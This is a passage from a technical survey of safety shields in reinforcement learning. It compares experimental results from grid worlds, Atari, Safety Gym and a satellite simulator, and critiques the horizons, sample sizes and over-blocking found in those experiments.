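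Testers can deliberately search for conditions that cause an accident, for example by running the robot on wet floors or with worn tyres. A single accident proves that a dangerous transition exists, so the designer can add it to the graph. The search does not show how common the transition is in normal use, because the testers chose the conditions. For the same reason, a search that finds no accidents provides no confidence bound.

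Neither method helps if the environment changes after training. Suppose the robot has slid on 20 of 1,000 fast passages, and then a new floor polish raises the slide probability to 20%. After 100 more passages and 20 more slides, the combined estimate is only 3.6%. Using only the latest 100 passages would give 20%, but 100 passages are too few to support a strict limit, because even with no slides the upper bound on the slide probability would be 3%.

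Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same. They cite other shields that adapt to changes but need a formula for the dynamics with adjustable parameters. If tyre grip is one of those parameters, such a shield could estimate it from small slips in ordinary driving and predict a dangerous slide before one occurs, as long as the formula is correct.

The filter in *When World Models Lie* adapts without such a formula. It compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, uses the errors to set a range of plausible states, and assumes the least safe state in that range. The range comes from adaptive conformal inference, which controls only how often predictions miss in the long run. With a 5% target, all the misses could still happen while the robot is on ice.

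## Experiments where the true risk can be calculated

The proofs give upper bounds on a shield's errors, but the actual errors may be much smaller. To measure them, researchers build the test environment as a small MDP and compare the shield's decisions with the true risk. Once the agent's policy is fixed, a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such models, can compute the policy's exact risk, including the risk of accidents too rare to appear in any test run.

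Knowing the true model also helps researchers find out why a shield fails. They can train the same agent without a shield, with a shield computed from the true model, and with one computed from a learned model. If even the true-model shield lets the agent exceed the risk limit, the problem is in the shield's rule or horizon. If only the learned-model shield does, the problem is in the learned model.

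| Experiment | Information given to the shield | States in the shield's model | How the researchers judged safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heck and colleagues | The true model | 15 to about 87,000 | Exact risk for most shields, simulation for the rest |
| *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* | The true model | Small grid worlds | Accidents during training |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Possible transitions and the agent's experience | 202 to 2,000 | Exact risk of the final policy |
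| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Samples from a simulator | 225 to 4,950 | 15 test episodes, three training runs |
| Galesloot and colleagues | Possible transitions and a fixed log | 26 to about 118,000 | Expected reward in the true MDP |

The method works only when a program can list every state that matters for safety and the shield can tell which state the system is in. The results therefore provide little evidence about shields that work from camera images or sample futures in a neural world model.

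### Errors that remain with a perfect model

Heck and colleagues gave every shield the true model, so any error came from the shield's rule. The four environments were a slippery corridor beside a pit, two drone deliveries, and a device that serves requests until its battery runs out. In each, they tested a greedy agent that pursued only reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They used three risk limits per environment, which made 36 combinations of environment, agent, and limit.

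The local rule, which allows any action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's, exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36. The shield built from a log of the agent's proposals, which adds a proposal only if the total risk stays within the limit, never exceeded it. Four of the combinations show how differently the shields behave:

| Agent and limit | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed by the zero-risk shield | Local rule: risk, choices allowed | Log-built shield: risk, choices allowed |
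|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, greedy, 1% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79.2% |
| Smaller drone task, greedy, 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Smaller drone task, timid, 5% | 1.4% | 55.4% | 0.2%, 72.8% | 1.1%, 85.5% |
| Smaller drone task, random, 20% | 96.2% | 72.2% | 5.2%, 83.9% | 0.0%, 72.2% |

In the first row, the local rule allowed every action the greedy agent proposed, and the resulting risk was almost 48 times the permitted level. The timid drone agent was within its risk limit without a shield, yet even the shield built from logs changed 14.5% of its choices.

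With the random agent, the log-built shield was no more permissive than the zero-risk shield. This is probably because it allows a risky choice only after a history that appears in its log, and a random agent seldom repeats a history. A version that ignores the history allowed 81.2% of the choices at a risk of 2.7%. For the greedy agent in the same environment, it allowed only 23.9%.

In most cases, the shield built from logs came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps. Heck and colleagues also found that even the slowest version, which updates itself while the agent works, handled about 700 decisions a second, including simulation time.

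MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds published with *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, also starts from the true model. The software generates the shield's model from the environment's definition, so the two always match. In one test, an agent had to cross tilted, slippery tiles beside lava. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava.

On average over five runs, agents with shields set to limits of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. A few falls are expected even with a correct shield, because these limits are above zero and apply to each action separately. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, despite the penalty.

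### Learned probabilities compared with true ones

Brorholt and colleagues hid the transition probabilities and gave the shield only a map of the possible transitions. They repeated each configuration 100 times. The table gives the average results for their default shield, which is robust, looks 100 steps ahead and has a risk limit of 5%.

| Environment | Task | States | Reward | Risk per episode |
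|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Avoid a plane that changes altitude at random | 1,665 | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Walk around a predator while sometimes slipping towards it | 400 | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole | 400 | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one | 202 | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it | 2,000 | 8.27 | 4.0% |

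Four of the five averages are below 5%, but some individual policies can still be dangerous when the average is low. For example, a mean risk of 4% could come from 90 policies with no risk and 10 with a risk of 40%.

The gravity environment shows most clearly how much reward is lost when a shield relies on an inaccurate model. Without a shield, the agent got a reward of 30.35 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes, even though crashes were penalized during training. With a shield computed from the true model, its reward was 19.86 and its risk was 4.5%. The learned shield reduced the risk to about the same level, but the agent got less than half as much reward as with the true-model shield. Both shields used the same rule, limit and horizon, so the lost reward must come from the learned model. Some of the loss comes from over-blocking, and some may come from the updates, since the agent has to adjust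 its policy whenever the shield changes.

During training, the learned shield allowed about as many accidents as the true-model shield in most environments.

Brorholt and colleagues also tracked the average total variation distance between the learned and true probabilities. It fell most at the first update, after 1,000 episodes, and barely changed after that. The agent kept collecting data on the few routes it used, which improved the estimates there but hardly affected the average over all states and actions. A model's average error is therefore a poor indicator of the quality of its shield.

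In the antlion environment, point estimates made the shield too restrictive, although they usually make shields too permissive. In one run of 10,000 episodes, the agents with interval-based shields reached the goal along narrow paths, while the agent with the point-estimate shield hardly left its starting area. A likely cause is the program's smoothing, which adds nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome. With two possible outcomes, a slip that has never occurred in 100 attempts still gets an estimated probability of 7.6%.

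### A horizon that ends before the danger

Brorholt and colleagues then varied the number of steps over which the shield assesses risk:

| Horizon in steps | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: risk | Gravity: reward | Gravity: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
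| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the agent chooses a road on the first step and then follows it for 100 steps. A shield can prevent an accident only at that first choice. With a shield horizon of up to 75 steps, the agent took the more rewarding road and ran the same 40.1% risk as an agent with no shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, the shield blocked that road, which removed the risk and almost halved the reward.

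Brorholt and colleagues describe a risk of slipping at each step of the road. If accidents were spread evenly along the road, about 32% of journeys would have ended in one by step 75, and a 75-step shield would have blocked the road. The sudden change in the results suggests that most of the accidents happen after step 75.

In the gravity environment, risk and reward both fell gradually as the horizon grew. With a horizon of 200 steps, the agent earned very little and its risk was far below the 5% limit, so the shield was probably blocking more actions than necessary as its worst-case assumptions added up.

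The horizon made little difference elsewhere. In the antlion and sinkholes environments, the average risk stayed between 3.1% and 4.9% at every setting. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so looking further ahead adds nothing.

### Why robust estimates were not always safer

The aircraft agent had an average risk of 8.3% even though its shield was robust. The agent found an imperfect route early and the shield then kept it there, as described in the section on missing data. The fallback rule explains how the average risk could exceed the 5% limit.

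The other plane moves at random, so the shield needs more data than it does for obstacles that stay in place. Most of the time, no action had a worst-case risk below 5%, so the shield instead allowed the actions whose worst-case risk was within one percentage point of the lowest. But an action's worst-case risk depends on both how dangerous it is and how often the agent has tried it. Suppose a familiar route has a true risk of 8% and an interval from 7% to 9%, while a rarely tried route has a true risk of 4% and an interval from 1% to 25%. The shield compares 9% with 25% and allows only the more dangerous route.

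An optimistic shield would compare the lower bounds with the 5% limit, so it would block the familiar route (7%) and let the agent try the safer one (1%). In the experiment, the agent with the learned shield earned slightly more than the one with the true-model shield because it took more risk.

More frequent updates did not solve the problem. When the program rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the aircraft agent's risk rose to 12.9%. In the antlion environment, the risk roughly doubled to 9.7% and the reward fell from 5.27 to −10.74. In the gravity environment, the risk dropped to zero, but the reward was −2.32, so the agent gained nothing from the task. Brorholt and colleagues found no update interval that worked best in every environment.

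### Point estimates and intervals with equal sampling

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoided this imbalance by sampling every action in every state equally often in a simulator, up to 20,000 times. They used two variants of each of three environments: a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. They tested four shields, all with a risk budget. One had the true probabilities, one used unsmoothed point estimates, and two used Clopper-Pearson intervals. Of these last two, one had a map of the possible transitions and the other had only the minimum transition probability.

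At small and moderate sample sizes, the point-estimate shield often exceeded the limit, sometimes while the agent earned high rewards, as in Pac-Man. The robust shields stayed within the limit in the tests. Agents using them earned less at first, but their rewards approached those obtained with the true-model shield as the number of samples increased. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest datasets produced intervals so wide that no robust shield existed.

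The data requirements are large even for toy problems. The bomb grid has 225 states and five actions, so drawing 20,000 samples for each state-action pair takes 22.5 million samples in total.

The researchers knew the true probabilities but estimated each policy's risk from test episodes. Calculating the risk exactly would have been difficult because the policy is a neural network whose choices can depend on the remaining risk budget and, in Pac-Man, on which coins are left. The researchers trained three agents per configuration and used only 15 episodes for each evaluation.

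Fifteen games per agent are too few to check a small risk limit. In ordinary Pac-Man, the limit is 5%, but a policy that loses 10% of its games would still have about a 21% chance of winning all 15. Even 45 games without a loss, 15 for each of the three agents, would only show with 95% confidence that the average risk is below 6.4%. At the same confidence level, confirming the 5% limit takes 59 games without a loss, and confirming the 1% limit in one of the bomb grids takes 299. The published averages combine evaluations from different points in training, which adds episodes but mixes different policies.

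The small samples can also make an acceptable shield look unsafe. A policy with a true risk of only 3% has a 37% chance of losing at least one of 15 games, and a single loss gives a rate of 6.7%, which is above the Pac-Man limit.

In the other four variants, the limit is 50%, and 15 episodes are more informative because a policy with a 70% risk would appear to meet it only about 5% of the time. For the two stricter limits, confidence in the robust shields has to come mainly from the proof.

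### Shields built from small datasets

Galesloot and colleagues tested shields when data are limited to a fixed log. They added a shield to two existing methods for improving a policy from logged data and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. They reported the average reward over all runs and over the worst ten.

Shielding helped most with small datasets. In the largest environment, a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with negative reward, but with little data these policies avoided the holes without reaching the goal. Larger datasets removed most of the difference between the shielded and unshielded methods.

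Several features of the experimental design favour the shield. It is given a map of the possible transitions, which such methods do not always require. The logs came from controllers that acted at random half the time in three environments and 95% of the time in the fourth. An unshielded method copies such a controller wherever data are scarce, so a shield can easily improve on it by blocking the worst random actions. Galesloot and colleagues also chose risk thresholds that worked well for small datasets.

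They inferred safety from reward. In their environments, only unsafe states give negative rewards, so a policy with a negative average reward must sometimes reach one. But a positive average does not show that a policy is safe. If reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and falling gave −1, a policy that fell in 40% of episodes and reached the goal in the rest would still average 0.2, ignoring discounting.

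In some environments, the old controller with a shield earned less reward as the log grew. The risk threshold was 0.2 in three of the four environments. When the log was small, the intervals around the risk estimates were wide, so an action could pass only if its estimated risk was far below the threshold. As the intervals narrowed, the shield began to admit actions with risks closer to the threshold, and the controller, which chose partly at random, took them. The shield was working as designed, since these actions were within the limit, but the wide intervals had provided an extra safety margin. To keep that margin, the designer would have to lower the threshold as the data accumulate.

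## Results on Atari, Safety Gym and similar benchmarks

Most video games and robot simulators have too many states for a program to calculate the true risk of each action. Researchers who test shields in them instead compare the number of accidents between agents trained with and without a shield.

### What the benchmarks measure

The Arcade Learning Environment lets agents play Atari 2600 games from the images on the screen. The games come without safety rules, so Giacobbe and colleagues wrote safety labels for the states of several games. In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli used these labels to build rules for five of them:

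| Game | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Assault | Being hit, or overheating the gun |
| Double Dunk (basketball) | Going out of bounds, or shooting before clearing the ball |
| Enduro (car racing) | Crashing the car |
| Kung-Fu Master | Losing a life or energy |
| Seaquest | Surfacing without a diver, being hit, or running out of oxygen |

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, simulates robots that drive around a floor to reach a series of goals, each worth one point. A robot can drive through the circles that mark hazards without losing points, so the fastest route is often unsafe. In 2024, Goodall and Belardinelli used three of its tasks. PointGoal1 has a simple robot, and CarGoal1 has one that is harder to steer. PointGoal2 has a larger floor, more obstacles, and vases that the robot must not hit. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, has more robots and tasks,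 but the shield experiments described here use the original.

The usual measures are reward, the number of violations during training, and the average number of violations per episode, often called the cost per episode. Each time step in an unsafe state counts as one violation, so a robot that stops in a hazard for 50 steps adds as many violations as one that enters 50 hazards for one step each.

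### Latent shielding on grids and cliffs

In 2021, He and colleagues tested latent shielding in two small environments of their own. In the first, an agent sees an image of a grid and has to reach black squares while avoiding red ones. The grid's layout is either fixed or newly generated. In the second, a car has to stop as close as possible to the edge of a cliff, but its controls sometimes stick and repeat the previous action.

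They compared the latent shield with no shield, the emulator-style shield of Giacobbe and colleagues, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The emulator-style shield searches ahead in the true simulator. CPO has no shield and changes the policy in small steps that should keep the average cost within a limit. The table gives averages over five agents.

| Environment | Violations | Latent shield | No shield | True-simulator shield | CPO |
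|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Per test episode | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 | 13.43 |
| Fixed grid | In training | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 | 16,455 |
| Generated grids | Per test episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 | 19.60 |
| Generated grids | In training | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 | 18,705 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | Per test episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | In training | 58.2 | 90.0 | 24.0 | 973 |
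| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | Per test episode | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | In training | 91.8 | 157.6 | 80.4 | 3,126 |

The latent shield cut test violations more than sevenfold on both kinds of grid, but it cut training violations by only 8% on generated grids. That reduction of 1,291 violations could easily be due to chance, because the unshielded agents' totals had a standard deviation of 4,686.

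The true-simulator shield had no violations on the grids, where moves are deterministic. At the cliff it had some violations during training, even though its model was perfect. The shield searches for a sequence of actions that avoids the edge, but stuck controls can prevent the car from carrying it out.

Its results also show that low reward doesn't always mean over-blocking. On generated grids, the agent earned 1,938 with the true-simulator shield, 6,825 without a shield and 8,084 with the latent shield. But an agent on a safe square can always stay there, so the true-simulator shield needs to block only moves onto red squares. The low reward must have another cause, such as slower learning or targets that the agent can reach only by crossing red squares.

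The comparison with CPO may overstate the latent shield's benefit. The shielded agent also received a penalty whenever the shield intervened, so some of the improvement may come from the penalty. CPO trained for twice as many steps on the grids and five times as many at the cliff, which gave it more time to accumulate violations. On the grids, its cost limit also allowed five violations per episode.

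### AMBS on Atari

In the 2023 Atari experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli trained DreamerV3 by itself, with AMBS, and with a Lagrangian penalty. The Lagrangian method subtracts a multiple of the predicted cost from the reward, and raises the multiple while the cost exceeds a limit. Each agent played 10 million steps. The emulator repeated the previous action a quarter of the time to add randomness.

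| Game | Violations: no shield | Violations: AMBS | Violations: Lagrangian | Best score: no shield | Best score: AMBS | Best score: Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 | 44,467 | 19,832 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 | 2,367 | 2,365 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 | 117,200 | 97,200 |
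| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 | 145,550 | 1,940 |

AMBS reduced violations in every game, by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung-Fu Master. It also matched or improved the best score, apart from a negligible drop in Enduro. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the high scores to the rules, which mostly forbid things a good player would avoid anyway.

Each entry comes from a single training run, and the best score from a single episode within that run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Goodall and Belardinelli's earlier Atari paper shows how much the violation totals can vary. It used the older DreamerV2 agent, with the same rule for Assault and the same number of frames. Without a shield, that agent had 11,726 violations, fewer than DreamerV3 had with AMBS.

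Rainbow and IQN, two standard agents with neither a world model nor a safety mechanism, also had fewer violations than AMBS in Enduro (108,000 and 129,012 respectively). The Lagrangian penalty led to more violations than no penalty in Enduro and Kung-Fu Master. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that it may need more tuning.

The shield's limit is a 10% risk of a violation within 30 steps, which gives a rough comparison for the totals. A run of 10 million steps contains about 333,000 periods of 30 steps, so a shield that only just met the limit would allow violations in about 33,000 of them. The totals for Assault and Kung-Fu Master are well below that. Enduro's total fits the limit only if its violations came in clusters of about four, and the published figures don't show whether they did.

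The effect of shielding on reward depends on the rule. In the earlier paper, Seaquest's rule also forbade surfacing with a diver while there was plenty of oxygen, unless all six divers were on board. Under that rule, shielding cut violations from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040.

### Why the agent and the shield fought for control

In Safety Gym, AMBS at first produced erratic rewards. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect the cause was conflict at hazards between the agent and the braking backup policy. The conflict could continue because AMBS doesn't shield the imagined futures in which the agent learns. In those futures, the robot is rewarded for reaching the goal even when it drives through a hazard, so the agent keeps proposing the same route in the real environment, where the shield rejects it.

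They tried three ways of giving the agent information about safety:

- PENL subtracts the predicted future cost from the predicted reward.
- PLPG does the same, and also gives an action less credit for its reward if the action makes it harder for the backup policy to stay safe.
- COPT subtracts the cost too, and reduces the weight of imagined futures that contain a violation.

COPT was meant to reduce the weight of unsafe futures to zero, but with the published formula and settings, a future with one violation still has a weight of about 0.5, compared with about 0.7 for a safe future.

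The comparison method was again DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty. It used the default penalty settings from SafeDreamer, a similar safe learning method by Weidong Huang and colleagues that also builds on DreamerV3. Goodall and Belardinelli did not run SafeDreamer itself. The table gives averages over five runs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and training frames | Measure | AMBS + PENL | AMBS + PLPG | AMBS + COPT | Lagrangian, no shield |
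|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million | Reward | 17.3 ± 3.3 | 17.8 ± 2.2 | 18.2 ± 1.7 | 19.2 ± 0.9 |
| PointGoal1, 1 million | Violations | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 13,937 ± 1,722 | 10,766 ± 2,877 | 24,996 ± 6,627 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million | Reward | 10.6 ± 2.6 | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 9.2 ± 4.1 | 15.8 ± 1.8 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million | Violations | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 30,673 ± 1,800 | 30,839 ± 4,647 | 52,157 ± 6,151 |
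| CarGoal1, 1 million | Reward | 8.9 ± 3.0 | 5.9 ± 2.3 | 6.0 ± 4.2 | 11.2 ± 4.1 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million | Violations | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 13,236 ± 3,294 | 14,500 ± 4,675 | 28,639 ± 4,644 |

The Safety Gym results are more reliable than the Atari ones because the violation intervals of the shielded and unshielded agents never overlap. AMBS reduced violations by 41% to 63%, but the best shielded agent still spent about 9 of every 1,000 training frames in an unsafe state. The shielded agents also earned less reward, by a third or more in PointGoal2. They were still improving there when training ended, so slow learning may explain part of the gap.

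It is unclear how much of the reduction in violations comes from the shield. PENL and COPT give the cost penalty a weight of 1 from the start and PLPG gives it 0.8, whereas the Lagrangian penalty starts at 0.01 and has to grow. An agent with a strong penalty and no shield might have avoided many of the same violations, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

Most violations occurred early in training. When Goodall and Belardinelli extended training on PointGoal1 from 1 million to 10 million frames, the four methods together had only 1.7 times as many violations. PENL became unstable in the longer runs and finished with a reward of 16.6, while the other methods finished between 18.7 and 19.7.

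### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer shields differ in how much they know before training starts:

| Method | Finite abstraction? | Learned dynamics model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process recovery shield, February 2026 | No | Yes, but the designer supplies the backup policy and a safe region |
| RECREG, exact version, October 2026 | Yes | No, the designer supplies the true probabilities |
| RECREG, counting version | Yes | Yes, estimated from counts |
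| RECREG, model-free version | No | No, it learns a table of risks directly |
| RECREG with DreamerV3 | No | Yes, a neural world model |
| PROSH, October 2025 | No | No, it learns a risk critic |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports results for ten control tasks, averaged over five runs. One comparison method, DMPS, is a shield that uses the exact dynamics and was tested on noise-free versions of the tasks. The others, CPO and PPO-Lag, use no shield and no prior knowledge. PPO-Lag adds a Lagrangian penalty to PPO, a common learning algorithm. Each cell gives the reward and the estimated probability of staying safe after training.

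| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart moving at a target speed | 30.7, 100% | 65.1, 100% | 152.0, 98% | 171.0, 81% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill without hitting a wall behind it | 91.3, 100% | 81.2, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88% |
| Reach a position past obstacles (hardest version) | 15.5, 100% | 11.3, 100% | 8.6, 92% | 33.4, 0% |
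| Drive along a road within a speed limit | 23.0, 100% | 22.8, 100% | 22.9, 97% | 22.9, 0% |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | 1,000, 100% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 98% | 624, 0% |

The Gaussian-process shield had no failures after training in any of the ten tasks. But it had temporary violations early in training, before its model was accurate, even though it started with a working backup policy.

In the pole-balancing task, CPO earned five times as much reward and failed 2% of the time. DMPS earned twice as much as the Gaussian-process shield without failing. Over-blocking may explain part of that difference, but DMPS also had an easier version of the task.

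The hopping robot's score of 1,000 is misleading because the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot can earn that score by staying upright for 1,000 steps without moving forward. The paper attributes the constant intervention to the small region in which its simple backup policy provably works.

PPO-Lag's failures in the driving tests are also odd, because it broke the speed limit in every test but earned no more reward than the agents that obeyed it. Better tuning would probably have made it safer without lowering its reward, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well penalties can work.

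Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG in small finite environments, with ten runs for each. It reached the required safety level in almost all of them, and fell short mainly in those with the most states. They also compared the exact version with the 2025 budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Both shields had the true probabilities:

| Task | Risk limit | RECREG: reward, risk | Budget shield: reward, risk |
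|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | −21.4, 4.9% | −26.0, 1.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 1.00, 0.0% | 0.93, 2.2% |
| Grid with coloured bombs | 1% | 26.3, 0.3% | 19.0, 1.5% |
| Small Pac-Man | 1% | 0.995, 0.3% | 0.966, 0.7% |

Each shield exceeded its limit once, by no more than the reported margin of error. RECREG achieved higher reward in every task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the other shield's agent having to learn risk budgets as well as actions.

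After each step, RECREG also subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation from its risk limit and carries the rest forward, because dividing the limit equally among all steps was found to be too restrictive.

They then combined RECREG with DreamerV3 and tested it on Seaquest under two rules, with five runs for each. The first resembles the 2023 rule. The second requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Under both rules, RECREG had a low violation rate and got more reward than AMBS and the Lagrangian agent. But an ordinary DreamerV3 agent also had a low violation rate under the first rule, because good play already satisfies most of it.

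### Gaps in the comparisons

These results are hard to combine because the papers share few tasks. Seaquest appears in three of them, but with four different rules. Even where the task is the same, the agents, training lengths and penalties differ. The papers also don't compare AMBS or RECREG directly with SafeDreamer, so the results don't show whether a shield is better than a well-tuned penalty in the same world model.

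Every method that learned its model from scratch had violations during training. The zero violation counts on the grids required the true simulator, and the exact version of RECREG requires the true probabilities. The published tables for AMBS give only totals for all of training, which don't show how safe the finished agent is.

The largest gap in the reported results is the lack of data on over-blocking, which is when a shield blocks safe actions. The score tables for latent shielding, AMBS and RECREG don't include the number of interventions. The Gaussian-process paper plots interventions per episode, but readers can't tell from a count which of the blocked actions were safe.

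Atari would allow a direct test of the shield's decisions, because a program can save the emulator's state and return to it. After training, researchers could sample blocked actions, execute each from its saved state, and let the agent play on for 30 steps. Repeating this about 740 times per action would estimate the action's true risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The same test on a sample of allowed actions would measure how often the shield allows unsafe ones.

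## Trials in simulators of engineered systems

Engineering simulators model a particular kind of machine, including details such as a draining battery or an outside disturbance, so they can test a shield against failures that don't occur in video games. Reed and Lahijanian's 2024 shield turns a learned Gaussian process model into grid cells with transition intervals. They tested it on a simulated satellite after first trying it on a much smaller system.

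### A two-dimensional system

The small system's state is a point in a square four units wide. The model learned the effect of each action from 1,000 observations, and random noise shifted the point by up to 0.01 in each direction at every step. Reed and Lahijanian set the risk limit at 5% and computed shields for three tasks.

The first task was to stay inside the square, and the second added obstacles. In the third, an agent had to travel repeatedly between a reward zone and a charging station. The reward zone lay in a wet area, and a wet agent could not enter the station until it had visited a drying area or waited three steps. Building each abstraction took about 16 minutes, and computing each shield took less than a second.

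Reed and Lahijanian simulated one million random starts of 1,000 steps each and found no violations, so the average risk per run is below about 0.0003% with 95% confidence. This is far below the 5% limit, which could mean that the shields block many acceptable actions. It could also result from the small noise, which leaves most actions either safe or clearly dangerous.

In the third task, the agent could still reach both places repeatedly. This shows only that the shield left the agent at least one workable route, although Reed and Lahijanian take the result as evidence of minimal interference.

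### Satellites in a flight-approved simulator

The larger test used Basilisk, a flight-approved simulator of spacecraft. An Earth-observing satellite chooses among 35 actions, each lasting up to a minute. It can point at the sun, send data to the ground, shed momentum from its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn it) or photograph one of 32 targets. It fails if its power drops below 20% or its wheels spin too fast.

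A spacecraft simulation can involve thousands of variables, but the shield used only six: power, wheel speed, the rotation rate around each of three axes, and the pointing error relative to the sun. The training data contained 125,000 one-minute transitions, about 87 days' worth, for each mode of operation. The grid had 51,450 abstract states. Building the abstraction took 17 hours, and computing the shield from it took under five minutes.

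Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites in random low Earth orbits, with an agent that chose actions at random. Without the shield, every satellite failed well before completing ten orbits, usually because it lost power. With the shield, all 1,000 survived all ten orbits.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result because it covers only the next two steps, or two minutes. The algorithm certified 59.6% of the abstract states and found no action it could certify in another 20.4%. Ten low orbits take roughly 15 hours, or 450 two-minute periods. A 5% risk in each period would make failure almost certain, so the two-minute guarantee cannot explain why all the satellites survived.

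When Reed and Lahijanian required safety for all time, no action passed. They suspect that the choice of variables is to blame. For example, the model includes how fast the wheels spin but not in which direction, so it can't predict whether a manoeuvre will speed them up or slow them down. The six variables also leave out whether the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, where pointing at the sun doesn't recharge it. Even with better variables, the error allowance δ in the intervals would push the worst-case risk over unlimited time to 1.

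The random agent is also easy to improve on. If it chooses evenly among 35 actions, it points at the sun on about 3% of its steps, so it is likely to run out of power. A simple rule that recharges the satellite whenever power is low might have prevented many of the same failures, but the experiment didn't include one.

The agent pursued no goal, so the test also did not measure how many useful photographs a shielded satellite can take. A trained agent might repeatedly push the satellite towards its limits to earn more reward, which a random agent would do only by chance. Reed and Lahijanian say that more evidence is needed on combining their shields with trained agents.

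The simulated satellite survived all 1,000 trials, so the risk of failure within ten orbits is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A five-year mission contains about 2,900 ten-orbit periods, and a 0.3% risk in each would still make failure almost certain. Basilisk supplied both the training data and the test, so the experiment can't reveal any differences between Basilisk and a real satellite.

### Computing times for grids

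The satellite grid averages only about six divisions per variable. Halving the width of every cell would increase the total to 3.3 million cells. Even if computing time grew only in proportion to the number of cells, the abstraction would take 45 days instead of 17 hours.

The coordinate changes that Brorholt and colleagues proposed in 2024 can avoid some of this computation. Their three test systems had known dynamics, and one, called a "satellite", is only a point that circles a centre among obstacles. The table shows each shield's size, computation time and effect on an agent trained in the original coordinates.

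| System | Coordinates | Cells | Computing time | Nodes in decision tree | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Original | 176,400 | 2 min 41 s | 4,913 | Reward 0.79 |
| Satellite | Changed | 27,300 | 10 s | 544 | Reward 1.50 |
| Bouncing ball | Original | 520,000 | 19 min | 940 | Cost 37.6 |
| Bouncing ball | Changed | 650 | 1.3 s | 49 | Cost 36.6 |
| Pole on a cart | Original | 900 | 0.51 s | 99 | Cost 0.019 |
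| Pole on a cart | Changed | 400 | 0.24 s | 32 | Cost 0.001 |

The decision tree stores the shield as a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. This takes far less memory than a list of cells, which matters for the small computers inside machines.

The satellite agent earned a reward of 1.12 without a shield. The shield in the original coordinates lowered that reward, and the one in the changed coordinates raised it. Over-blocking around the central obstacle probably explains much of the difference.

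The bouncing ball shield took only 19 minutes to compute because its transitions were found by sampling. A method that guarantees finding every transition took 41 hours. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) turned the sampling method into an automatic tool. The tool draws random outcomes from a simulator, so it can miss a rare but dangerous one. Users can make this less likely by repeating the sampling, and can test the finished shield in further simulations.

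Users can also leave variables out of the grid, and the tool then fixes them at their starting values. If a robot starts empty and the user leaves out its load, the tool computes the shield as if the robot were always empty. A loaded robot may need longer to brake, so the shield could let it drive too fast.

### Phone networks, trains and robot arms

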